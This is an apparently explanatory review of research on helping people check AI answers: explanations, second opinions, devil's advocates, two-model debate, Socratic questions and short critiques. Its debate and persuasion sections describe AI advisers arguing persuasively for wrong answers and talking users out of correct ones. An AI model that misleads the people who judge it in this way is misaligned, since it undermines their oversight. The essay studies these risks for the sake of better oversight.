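With ChatGPT's explanations, students used more of its right answers and also recovered from more of its wrong ones. They did better than ChatGPT, which was right 60% of the time. This is what a critic or assistant should achieve, and greater deference can't explain it, because deference would have lowered recovery. But each group had only 20 students, who recovered in 38 of 80 cases with explanations and 22 of 80 in the comparison group. Both groups saw the same four wrong answers, and four other questions might have given a different result.

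ChatGPT was wrong on 40% of the logic questions, and the DeepMind assistant was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences, so the rate of AI errors doesn't explain the contrast with fact-checking. Other differences between the tasks probably matter more.

An LSAT question contains everything a student needs to answer it, so the student can reread a few lines to check whether an explanation describes the argument correctly. The text serves as evidence for checking the explanation, as quotes did in the DeepMind study. By contrast, a reader of the two explanations about Joe Torre had to know his ranking or look it up.

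The explanations also differed in form. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on each of the four answers, describing the answer's content and how it related to the argument. The result was closer to a set of notes than to a case for one verdict, and even when ChatGPT chose the wrong answer, it had still written about the right one. In the fact-checking studies, ordinary explanations were meant to justify a single verdict. Two-sided explanations covered both possibilities, but the model had to argue for each side whether or not it had good reasons.

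The models also differed in capability. ChatGPT-5 is newer than GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its comments on the individual answers may have been sound even where its final choice was not. The researchers say their experiments can't separate the effects of the task, the model and the quality of the explanations.

Their experiments with visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern, suggest that the benefit doesn't extend to every self-contained task. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a text explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered to the model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer, and 48.8% with the explanation added. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In another experiment, with 100 students, those who read a text explanation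 recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences in recovery were not significant. To check a sentence about shapes, a student has to translate it back into an image, which is harder than comparing a sentence with a written argument.

The comparison groups also differ between studies. The fact-checking experiments compared explanations with no help, while every student in the LSAT experiment saw ChatGPT's answer. A wrong answer may have misled students who would have solved the question alone. Explanations clearly did better than the bare answer, but without an unaided group, it is unclear whether the 47.5% recovery rate is higher or lower than these students would have managed on their own.

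## Second opinions, devil's advocates and debate

Most of the fact-checking assistants gave people one view of a claim. A designer can add a second source that may contradict the assistant, such as another adviser with its own opinion, a "devil's advocate" that always objects, or an opponent that argues for a different answer. In experiments, bare second opinions made people reject more wrong advice but also more right advice. Debates between two models helped people more, at least when the judges could trust the quotes.

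### What a disagreement reveals

When two advisers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but the user can't tell which. How much the user should doubt the first adviser depends on how often the second one objects to right answers.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 25 of 100 answers. A second adviser objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which is 15 of each. An objection from this adviser therefore raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 25% to 50%. A devil's advocate that objects to every answer leaves the chance at 25%. The user can learn from the advocate only by checking its arguments, and only if they tend to be stronger against wrong answers than against right ones.

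### A second opinion beside every answer

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative. An AI predicted 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's prediction. Three other groups also saw another crowdworker's judgment, without reasons. The researchers had collected these judgments beforehand from peers who agreed with the AI often, about half the time, or seldom.

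All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and none significantly changed accuracy. When the peers usually agreed with the AI, people followed its wrong predictions 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right ones 6 points more often. Because right predictions were three times as common as wrong ones, accuracy fell by about 1.6 points overall, which could be due to chance. At these rates, second opinions would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

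We can also use the published agreement rates to calculate how useful the peers' objections were as warnings. The AI was wrong about 25% of the reviews.

| How often peers agreed with the AI | Objected when the AI was right | Objected when the AI was wrong | Share of objections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually (77%) | 18% | 40% | 43% |
| Half the time (50%) | 49% | 53% | 27% |
| Seldom (30%) | 69% | 73% | 26% |

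A peer's objection was a useful warning if the peer usually agreed with the AI, but almost worthless if the peer seldom did. People reacted about equally strongly in both cases.

They also reacted much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant without a second opinion followed 87% of right predictions and 79% of wrong ones. When a peer who usually agreed with the AI objected, these figures fell to 67% and 55%. d′ is about 0.3 in both cases, so the objections made people more suspicious of the AI but no better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's overall accuracy, without working out who was right about each review.

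The participants may have had little else to rely on. Half finished the task in under three minutes, although the 20 reviews contained nearly 6,000 words, so many people can't have read them properly. More careful readers might use a disagreement to decide which reviews to reread.

A second experiment, with 516 people, reused the peers' judgments but told some participants that the judgments came from another AI. This label didn't significantly change how people relied on the first AI. Two of the four versions significantly lowered accuracy, one with the peer label and one with the AI label. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a real second model, which might make the same mistakes as the first.

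### A second opinion on request

If objections to right answers cause the harm, letting people request a second opinion only when they have doubts might help. Lu and colleagues tested this in a 336-person study where a button revealed the peer's judgment. Only 34% of participants ever pressed it when the peers usually agreed with the AI, and 39% when the peers seldom agreed. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, and overreliance did not fall significantly.

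The results look better for the 31 people who asked at least once for the opinion of peers who usually agreed with the AI. They followed 47% of its wrong predictions, compared with 61% for people of similar background who had no button to request a second opinion. Their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for those without the button, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures imply a d′ of about 0.9 with the button and 0.5 without it, which is the study's best sign of improved judgment.

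It is also weak evidence. The researchers looked at this group only after finding no benefit overall, and people who choose to press a button may be more careful than others in ways that age, education and a short reasoning test don't capture. They asked for help on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, so they were hardly better than chance at telling when they needed it. People who asked for the opinions of peers who seldom agreed with the AI became less likely to follow its predictions, whether those were right or wrong.

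### When the advisers agree

A second adviser that rarely objects will often confirm the first one's answer, sometimes when that answer is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how people respond to agreement among several AIs. In the main experiment, 260 people predicted a person's income level, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They made a prediction, read advice with reasons from one, three or five AIs, and then decided again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

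People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task. Five AIs brought no further gain. The table shows what people did when most of the three AIs disagreed with their first prediction.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: all three agreed | Switched to a right majority: one dissented | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: all three agreed | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissented |
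|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much more willing to keep their own answer against the majority, whether that answer was right or wrong. If someone switches to the majority equally often whether it is right or wrong, the share of right majorities they follow and the share of wrong ones they resist add up to 100%. Here the sums ranged from 91% to 111%, and dissent did not consistently raise them. So there is little sign that the dissenter made people better at telling when the majority was wrong.

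Deferring more to unanimous advice can be sensible if unanimous panels are right more often than split ones. When five AIs split three to two, reading their advice did not significantly improve people's predictions. Some participants said they found disagreement among the AIs confusing.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI advised people by combining an assessment of an image with an assessment of listed attributes. When its advice was wrong, people overrode it 46.5% of the time if the two assessments disagreed and 31.2% of the time if they agreed. The paper concludes that visible agreement discouraged people from overriding wrong advice, but visible conflict did not encourage them to do so. A second model that confirms an answer could therefore make an error harder to catch.

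### An advocate assigned to object

To prevent easy agreement, a group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever it favors, a practice much older than language models. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they say, which is hard to imitate by playing a role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the role can threaten the advocate's acceptance in the group.

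A language model doesn't risk its standing in a group by disagreeing, but its objection can still be a pretense. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the prompt for an AI advocate instructs the model to identify the applicant the group prefers and give "strong reasons" for a different one, in at most 75 words. The model must not invent facts or reveal what type of intervention its message is. It will argue against the group's choice whether that applicant is the best or the worst, and the group may mistake the assigned argument for a considered opinion.

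The AI equivalent of a sincere dissenter would be a critic that objects only when it judges the answer to be wrong. If its judgments were better than chance, the objection itself would be evidence that the answer is wrong. An assigned devil's advocate objects whether or not the answer is right, so only its arguments are informative.

Chiang and colleagues tested assigned devil's advocates with 350 people in 120 small groups, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction and saw an AI's. The group then discussed the case in a chat and decided by majority vote. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI without data on Black defendants with few prior offenses, and it was right in only 37.5% of those cases, compared with 62.5% of the others.

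GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. In the static versions, it posted three short critiques at the start of the discussion and nothing after that. In the interactive versions, it replied whenever a participant gave reasons for the position it opposed.

Only the interactive advocate that challenged the AI significantly improved group accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The interval barely excludes zero, and with four versions tested, there was nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ significantly from the control groups even if none had any effect. No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. The static advocate that challenged the AI may even have led groups to follow more of the AI's right predictions, perhaps because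 they considered the objections and found them weak, but this effect was not significant either.

The interactive advocate helped mainly on the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on. It brought no reliable gain on cases involving Black defendants with few prior offenses, where groups most needed to doubt the AI. The advocate had the AI's prediction but no information about the gap in its training data. In one discussion, a static advocate produced the right question about the AI, which was called RiskComp: "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" But the group had no good way to find out, because the only Black defendants in the practice cases had many prior offenses.

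Groups with the interactive advocate that challenged the AI wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate and had the highest accuracy. Yet their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did. A company that judged advocates by user ratings might drop the version that worked best. Advocates that challenged the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Some participants lost patience when an advocate repeated itself.

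### Two models on opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and attack each other's cases, and a person or another model judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story. A tool marked the quotes that matched the text exactly.

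In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the two answers while a person or another model questioned it. The researchers assigned the arguing model the wrong answer half the time. Both formats had the same total word limit.

Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser (consultancy) and 88% with a debate. Debate was significantly better than consultancy whether or not the judges could ask questions. Simple deference can't explain any of these gains, since a judge who always believed the single adviser would be right 50% of the time. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89% of such questions correctly, although Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of that study's untimed readers had answered correctly.

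The judges' mistakes suggest why a second debater helps. Judges with a single adviser most often went wrong by failing to draw out key quotes that an adviser arguing for the wrong answer had omitted. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply them. When judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotes.

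In a separate test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue and rose when they could only quote. This matches the DeepMind fact-checking study, in which people did better with quotes alone than when they also saw reasoning and a verdict.

Several features of the experiment favored debate. A normal assistant would be wrong much less than half the time, so trusting it would lead to fewer mistakes than trusting the adviser did here. The judges also knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, but when a user reads an answer and a critique, both may be wrong. Finally, the 21 judges were unusually well prepared. The researchers had selected them from 30 recruits, partly for the quality of their explanations, and the judges had practiced for five weeks.

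### Debate without verified quotes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison without a hidden text or a quotation tool. They tested 507 people in five conditions on topics unfamiliar to most of the public. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the wider topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

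Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%). The direction matches the earlier result, but the evidence is weaker than the increase suggests. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of 9 points could be chance. The 57.6% is also not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group happened to start unusually low, so some of its rise may be regression to the mean.

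Still, 57.6% is far below the 88% that judges reached with verified quotes. Khan and colleagues had warned that without such quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could invent "an alternative narrative". The studies differ widely in judges, topics and starting knowledge, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the quotes.

Earlier results were mixed too. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which short debates did not help people with the same kind of reading questions, and another in which debate consistently beat answering directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. A third study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognizing right answers. Debate would therefore be less useful to experts who review an AI's work in their own field.

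Judges' confidence after a debate may help them decide which answers need more checking. In the story experiment, judgments people made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered 65% of the questions. In the newer study, judgments with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level.

Having several people judge the same debate also seemed to help. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Among AI judges, discussion could favor the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.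 A product that has copies of one model settle their differences before the user sees the result could therefore suppress a sound objection.

### When the critic argues better

Debate favors the right answer only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by having them write up to 32 versions of an argument and having another model pick the most convincing one. When both debaters became more persuasive, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately, because the debater with the right answer gained more. When a single adviser became more persuasive, the same judge became less accurate, because the adviser improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

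They rated debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

If arguing for the right answer is worth 100 points, a debater with the right answer beats an equally skilled opponent 64% of the time. If the opponent is 200 points stronger, the opponent has a net lead of 100 points and wins 64% of the time.

A critic often has an advantage over the answer it criticizes. It may be a stronger model, and its critique usually comes last, with no reply. If the critic is also more likely to be right, this may do little harm overall. But when it criticizes a correct answer, the user reads a skilled argument for the wrong side and no defense of the answer.

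*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive an AI's arguments could be. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity. The experiments measured persuasion, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and none involved reviewing an AI's answer.

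The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Limiting the length of critiques might therefore make it harder for a critic to persuade users by volume, but it could also remove the evidence they need to check the objection. Researchers could test this by having a model write short and long objections to the same set of answers, half of which are correct, and counting how many correct answers users abandon after reading each kind.

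## Questions in place of explanations

An AI that argues well can talk a user out of a correct answer. A question doesn't openly argue for anything, and the user has to draw the conclusion. In an experiment at MIT, people spotted more flawed arguments when an AI asked about the flaw than when it explained the flaw. But that AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a misleading question. Later studies provide more evidence about how questions fail than about how often they help.

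### The MIT experiment

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) gave 204 people short statements on socially divisive topics. Each statement made a claim and gave a reason for it, and participants judged whether the claim followed logically from the reason. They had either no help, an AI's explanation of why the claim did or did not follow, or the same point phrased as a question.

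Microsoft's example about Britain's Equality Bill comes from this experiment. The table shortens the question slightly and adds an invented explanation for comparison.

| Condition | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No help | Government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity. Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. |
| Explanation | The statement, and: The claim does not follow, because the failure of one bill does not show that other government actions would fail. |
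| Question | The statement, and: If one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, does it follow that other government actions cannot? |

People recognized significantly more of the flawed statements with questions than with explanations or no help. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for one statement, which claimed that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half of the participants considered the plain statement logical. With an AI question about whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the fallacy. These figures don't compare the question with an explanation.

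Questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. That could be useful if people then looked for the information. But people don't need more facts to judge whether a claim follows from its reason. Those who wanted more may have begun to wonder whether the claim was true, which is a different question, or they may have felt less sure of themselves.

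### Why asking might work better than telling

A user can accept or dismiss an explanation without following its reasoning, because it states the conclusion. The question about the Equality Bill leaves the conclusion out. To answer it, the user has to compare one bill with everything else a government might do, and see that the bill is little evidence of the rest. Danry and colleagues describe an AI that asks such questions as a "critical thinking stimulator rather than an information teller".

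Questions brought people closer to the AI's view of the flawed statements than explanations did. The AI was always right, so anyone who adopted its explanations would have judged every statement correctly. People who saw explanations must have ignored, misunderstood or rejected some of them, so reduced deference to the AI can't be why questions did better here.

The topics may partly explain this result. Someone who believes that government can't create equality has a motive to dismiss an AI that calls an argument for that view flawed, and may find it harder to dismiss a flaw they noticed themselves. If so, the benefit might be smaller for spreadsheets or meeting summaries, where users have less stake in the conclusion.

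It also means that the experiment supports a narrower claim than designers tend to take from it. Microsoft presents questions as a way to reduce overreliance, and people who saw questions did accept fewer flawed statements. But the questions came from a critic that was always right. A method that makes people more likely to adopt a critic's view is dangerous when the critic is wrong, and the experiment included no questions that pointed to nonexistent flaws.

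The reported gain also covers only flawed statements. Suppose the figures for the Counter-Strike statement held for all flawed statements, so that people caught 50% of them without help and 70% with questions. Suppose also that people without help rejected 20% of valid statements. If people with questions also rejected 20%, d′ would rise from 0.84 to 1.37, a large improvement in judgment. If they rejected 38%, d′ would stay about the same, and the questions would only have made them more suspicious.

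### Questions that give the answer away

The question about the Equality Bill nearly names the fallacy, so someone can reject the statement with little reasoning, as they could after reading a critique. The benefit might therefore come mostly from how the question restates the argument rather than from its being phrased as a question.

Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the pointed question with a neutral question, such as "Does the claim follow from the reason?" They could also compare it with a restatement that gives no verdict, such as "The reason concerns one bill, and the claim concerns all government action." If the restatement worked as well as the pointed question, people would have benefited from seeing the argument laid out clearly, not from having to answer a question.

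Restating an argument can also change it. The original claim was that video games cause aggression. The AI asked whether *anyone* who plays them will be aggressive, which is a much stronger claim. Smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it, and games could likewise cause some aggression without affecting every player. One stabbing is poor evidence for either claim, so the question still led people to the right judgment. But a user who had good evidence for the weaker claim might drop it after being asked about the stronger one.

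A question can also hide a factual error. The claim that Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill is false, because Parliament passed the bill and the Equality Act 2010 is still in force. When the AI asks what follows "if one bill in Britain did not lead to equality of opportunity", it directs the user to the logic and ignores the false premise. Ignoring it is fair in a test of logic, which takes the premises as given, but in a product a user might correct the reasoning and still repeat the false claim about the law.

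The wording of a question can change what people believe. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a classic study in which Loftus and Palmer showed people a video of a car accident and asked about the cars' speed. People's estimates varied markedly with the verb in the question, such as "collided", "bumped" or "hit". The paper itself is about witness interviews, and it reports that a conversational AI amplified false memories in them. The effect may be weaker when a user reviews a document, because the user can usually look at it again, while a witness has only a memory to rely on. It is most likely to matter when the user can't check easily.

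A misleading question may be harder to resist than a mistaken critique. Suppose a library lends only to members and Ana is not a member. It follows that the library won't lend to Ana. If a critic called this argument invalid, the user could refute the claim. If it instead asked "Could there be other reasons why the library turns people away?", the answer would be yes. The question contains no false claim to refute, but it is irrelevant to the argument, and a user who takes it as a hint will reject a sound conclusion.

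### When evidence falls short of proof

The MIT statements were one or two sentences long, and everything the participants needed was on the screen. Each statement contained a single inference, so it was clear which step to examine. A report or a long chatbot answer may contain dozens of steps. Asking about one step directs the user's attention to it, so a model that asks about a sound step will draw attention away from the faulty one.

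Most outputs also rest on evidence that makes a conclusion likely without proving it. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the MIT method with a medical example. In the explanation, a patient's headache is the reason for concluding that they have the flu. The question is: "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?"

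The answer is no, since headaches have many causes. But it would also be no for a patient who does have the flu. Few diagnoses follow with certainty from one symptom, so a doctor who took each "no" as a reason for doubt would doubt correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones. A more useful question would be whether the headache makes flu more likely than the alternatives. Answering that takes medical knowledge, whereas anyone can see the gap in the Equality Bill argument.

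### Ten kinds of question

Fischer and colleagues count this sort of question as one of ten that a system could ask someone deciding whether to follow its recommendation. They started from a set of Socratic questions written for teachers, which probe parts of a person's thinking such as assumptions and implications. They matched these with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly have about AI systems. The bank helps designers find an explanation that answers a user's question. Fischer and colleagues used it in reverse, drawing on explanations to write questions for the user.

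The examples in the table follow the taxonomy's descriptions and mostly concern a doctor who is choosing a treatment.

| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Details of the case | How long ago was the patient's earlier surgery, and where on the spine? |
| Relevance of the data | Does this symptom matter for this patient? |
| The data behind the system | Do the system's training data include enough women? |
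| Whether the recommendation follows | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could another disease cause the same symptoms? |
| The user's assumptions | What did you expect before you saw the recommendation? |
| Other people's preferences | Would the patient rather avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | What trade-offs does this treatment involve? |
| Changes that might help | Could the patient stop smoking before surgery? |
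| How the system behaves | Would it recommend the same treatment if the patient were slightly older? |

Fischer and colleagues say that the fourth type "merely reformulates a causal explanation". Several of the others concern information that the system doesn't have, so an explanation couldn't provide it. The system may have a record that a patient once had back surgery, but not the date of the surgery or how the patient feels about hospitals. A critic couldn't honestly give a verdict in such a case. A question is more suitable because the user's answer can add information to the decision.

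Some types of question also provide a criterion for when to ask them. If a model treats patients differently from the age of 50, the system can ask about age when the patient is 48. If a patient differs greatly from the people in the training data, the system can point that out. These questions would be good signals to verify a recommendation if errors are more common near a threshold or for unusual patients. That is plausible, but a designer would need to check it for each system.

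The paper proposes the taxonomy but leaves the effectiveness of the questions to future work. Feedback on the taxonomy came from short conversations with an orthopedic surgeon, an orthopedic researcher and three education researchers, who all considered it relevant. The two medical experts added that questions should help and not irritate.

### What clinicians thought

In a later project, the group added questions to a copy of a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with six spine specialists about this modified copy. The screen showed the predicted success of three treatments, with questions below. One asked whether the prediction had changed the clinician's first judgment and, if so, why. Another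 asked when the patient's earlier surgery took place.

The specialists generally thought the questions would not help them much. They already considered previous surgery routinely, and they thought some other factors, such as the patient's age, were less important. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise follow the prediction without understanding it. For example, the system lowers its estimate for surgery if the patient has had an operation before, but an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. A novice who is asked for the date might realize that the estimate is too low.

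These are opinions from six people, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Experts may also overestimate how reliably they consider the obvious factors. Still, their main complaint points to a limit of the MIT result. A question helps when it raises something the user would have missed, and such questions are harder to write for users who know more. The specialists also wanted timely questions they could answer and act on.

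A question can contain a claim that goes unexamined, as one in the prototype shows. It asked whether the patient's expectation of recovery could be changed from "no" to "yes", and added that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from about 23% to 46%. The system had found this by trying different entries and looking for a small change with a large effect on the prediction. The result shows how the model's prediction changes with the entry, but not that persuading a patient to expect recovery would make surgery more effective, since people may expect to recover because they are less ill. A clinician who concentrates on whether the expectation can be changed may never ask whether changing it would improve the outcome.

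### Questions written by a language model

The clinicians' questions were written in advance. To produce such questions automatically, Fischer and colleagues use a tool called LIME, which estimates how much each piece of patient information counted for or against a prediction. They then give the prediction and these factors to a language model, which writes a question.

One of the resulting questions asked why the clinician would favor conservative care when the patient's expected recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions gave cause for concern. The model had followed its instructions to ask about the reasons against the option, so the question names three reasons against conservative care and none in favor. The system could produce a similar question for any recommendation with drawbacks, including the best available. It works like an assigned devil's advocate, and the user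 has to judge how much the three concerns matter.

A few of the generated questions wrongly mentioned variables, such as hemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data or the explanation given to the model. Fischer and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such questions could mislead people. A doctor might order an unnecessary blood test or assume that hemoglobin had affected the recommendation. They suggest letting the model look up medical knowledge before it writes the questions. This might make the questions more relevant, but it could also lead the model to ask about more things that played no part in the prediction. Checking each question against the list of variables would catch mentions of missing variables more directly.

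Designers can avoid leading questions by asking more open ones. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a writing chatbot for students with a "Think" mode that chooses among six types of Socratic question at each turn. One type is a request for clarification ("What do you mean by ...?"), and the model is instructed not to categorize a student's answer before understanding it. Open questions suit a conversation about the student's own ideas, but they don't show a person reviewing an AI's answer where the error might be. As a question locates a flaw more precisely, it becomes more like a critique and does more harm if the flaw isn't real.

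### Learning from questions

Recent experiments with language models have mostly tested whether people learn more when a chatbot withholds the answer. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three that required more thought. Each of the 85 participants used one of the four to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with the standard chatbot learned least but felt they understood a lot. The chatbot that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains, without a proportional rise in frustration. Another, which used "future-self explanations", took more mental effort, and its users judged their own understanding most accurately.

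The study had only about 21 people in each of its four groups, and Eleftheriou and colleagues call it exploratory. Hints also differ from questions because a hint can supply part of the answer. Research on questions has had mixed results. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite experiments in which people reflected more with an assistant that asked questions than with one that focused on answers. They also cite work in which questions increased engagement but not learning.

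Fischer and colleagues argue that evaluations should do more than count correct decisions. They propose asking users whether a system helped them, for instance, to compare options or notice their own assumptions. Such ratings could explain why a question works, but they are poor evidence that it works, because people who feel they have thought carefully may be no better at the task. The students with the standard chatbot felt that they understood, but this did not mean they performed better.

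Questions might still have an advantage over explanations if they teach people to check for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed news items with an AI over a month. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher while they had the AI's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy at judging new items alone right after a session had fallen by 15.3 points, mainly because they missed more fake items. Their unaided accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they may have been less careful for a while after a session rather than lost any skill.

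In MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry, who worked on both this study and the 2023 experiment, says that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while AIs that "ask" are better at getting people to learn to discern the truth. Danry calls the choice "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". The accuracy figures cover the AI dialogues as a whole, so they don't compare the two approaches. A direct test would give half of the participants questions and the other half explanations for a month, include some misleading ones of each kind, and then measure how well both groups judge new true and false items without help.

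## Short critiques beside AI suggestions

Much of the AI output that people review at work has no single right answer. For example, an AI might suggest reasonable but one-sided criteria for ranking job applicants. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a two-sentence critique beside each suggestion makes people think harder about it. Participants who saw these critiques, which the Microsoft-led team calls "provocations", gave many examples of careful thought. But they did not score higher on questionnaires about reflection, and the study did not measure whether they made better choices.

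### The argument for AI as a provocateur

Sarkar (2024) argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* that AI should sometimes act as a provocateur, criticizing people's work instead of doing it for them. In Sarkar's main example, a history professor asks Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot answers that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy but owned hundreds of slaves. To judge this answer, a historian would need to check its facts and also ask who put the account together, which sources they used and how other accounts differ. Sarkar suggests that the chatbot could show questions like these beside its answer, or lay out the evidence for and against its claims.

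The argument starts from a change in office work, where people write less text and code themselves and spend more time choosing and editing AI output. Sarkar warns that some may do this passively. The evidence that software can counteract this passivity comes mainly from education. In one study, software that periodically showed students questions such as "what kind of image have I created from the text?" brought lasting gains in reading comprehension.

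Students are supposed to learn from a text, while office workers usually want to finish a task. Sarkar accepts that the results with students may not carry over to office workers, and that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". Drosos and colleagues tested whether critiques could work for professionals.

### How the interface worked

Participants ranked either charities' grant applications or films, though the paper also mentions job applicants and houses as things people might rank. The user loads a spreadsheet and enters a goal, such as "Prioritize children". The AI suggests factors for the ranking, each on a card with a criterion and a level of importance. When the user clicks "Apply", the AI judges which rows meet the criterion. Each row's score is the sum of the weights of the factors it meets (1 for high importance, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low), and the highest-scoring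 rows move to the top. The user can edit, delete or add factors.

| Suggested factor | Criterion | Critique, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Words such as "children" or "families" | May miss grants that help children indirectly; try words such as "school" or "playground" |
| Amount of grant | Higher amounts | Larger grants may not do more for children; consider the project's scope and efficiency |
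| Past performance | A reputation for successful projects for children | The spreadsheet has no such data, and the factor could favor established organizations |

Each critique appeared in a yellow box on the card it criticized, so it could address one specific suggestion and users could read the two together with little extra effort. The researchers limited critiques to two sentences to prevent information overload. They worded them as plain warnings rather than as remarks by an AI character, because earlier studies had found that a character's identity and style can change how people respond.

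The system produced a critique of every factor it suggested. The model generated each factor and its critique in response to a single request, so it was criticizing its own suggestion. Its instructions also required it to describe a case for the opposite criterion even if it identified no risk. As with an assigned devil's advocate, the presence of a critique therefore did not indicate that a suggestion was bad.

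### What the researchers measured

Nearly all of the 24 participants were experienced spreadsheet users. Half saw the critiques and half used the same interface without them. Nobody tried both versions, because someone who had seen the critiques might have stayed more critical without them. Within each group, six people ranked charities and six ranked films. Everyone on the same task started with the same goal and suggested factors. They thought aloud as they worked, then completed questionnaires and an interview.

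| Measure | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final charity lists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of final film lists | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions in the interface (total) | 155 | 152 |
| General reflection, from 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Reflection on working with the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.29 | 5.04 |

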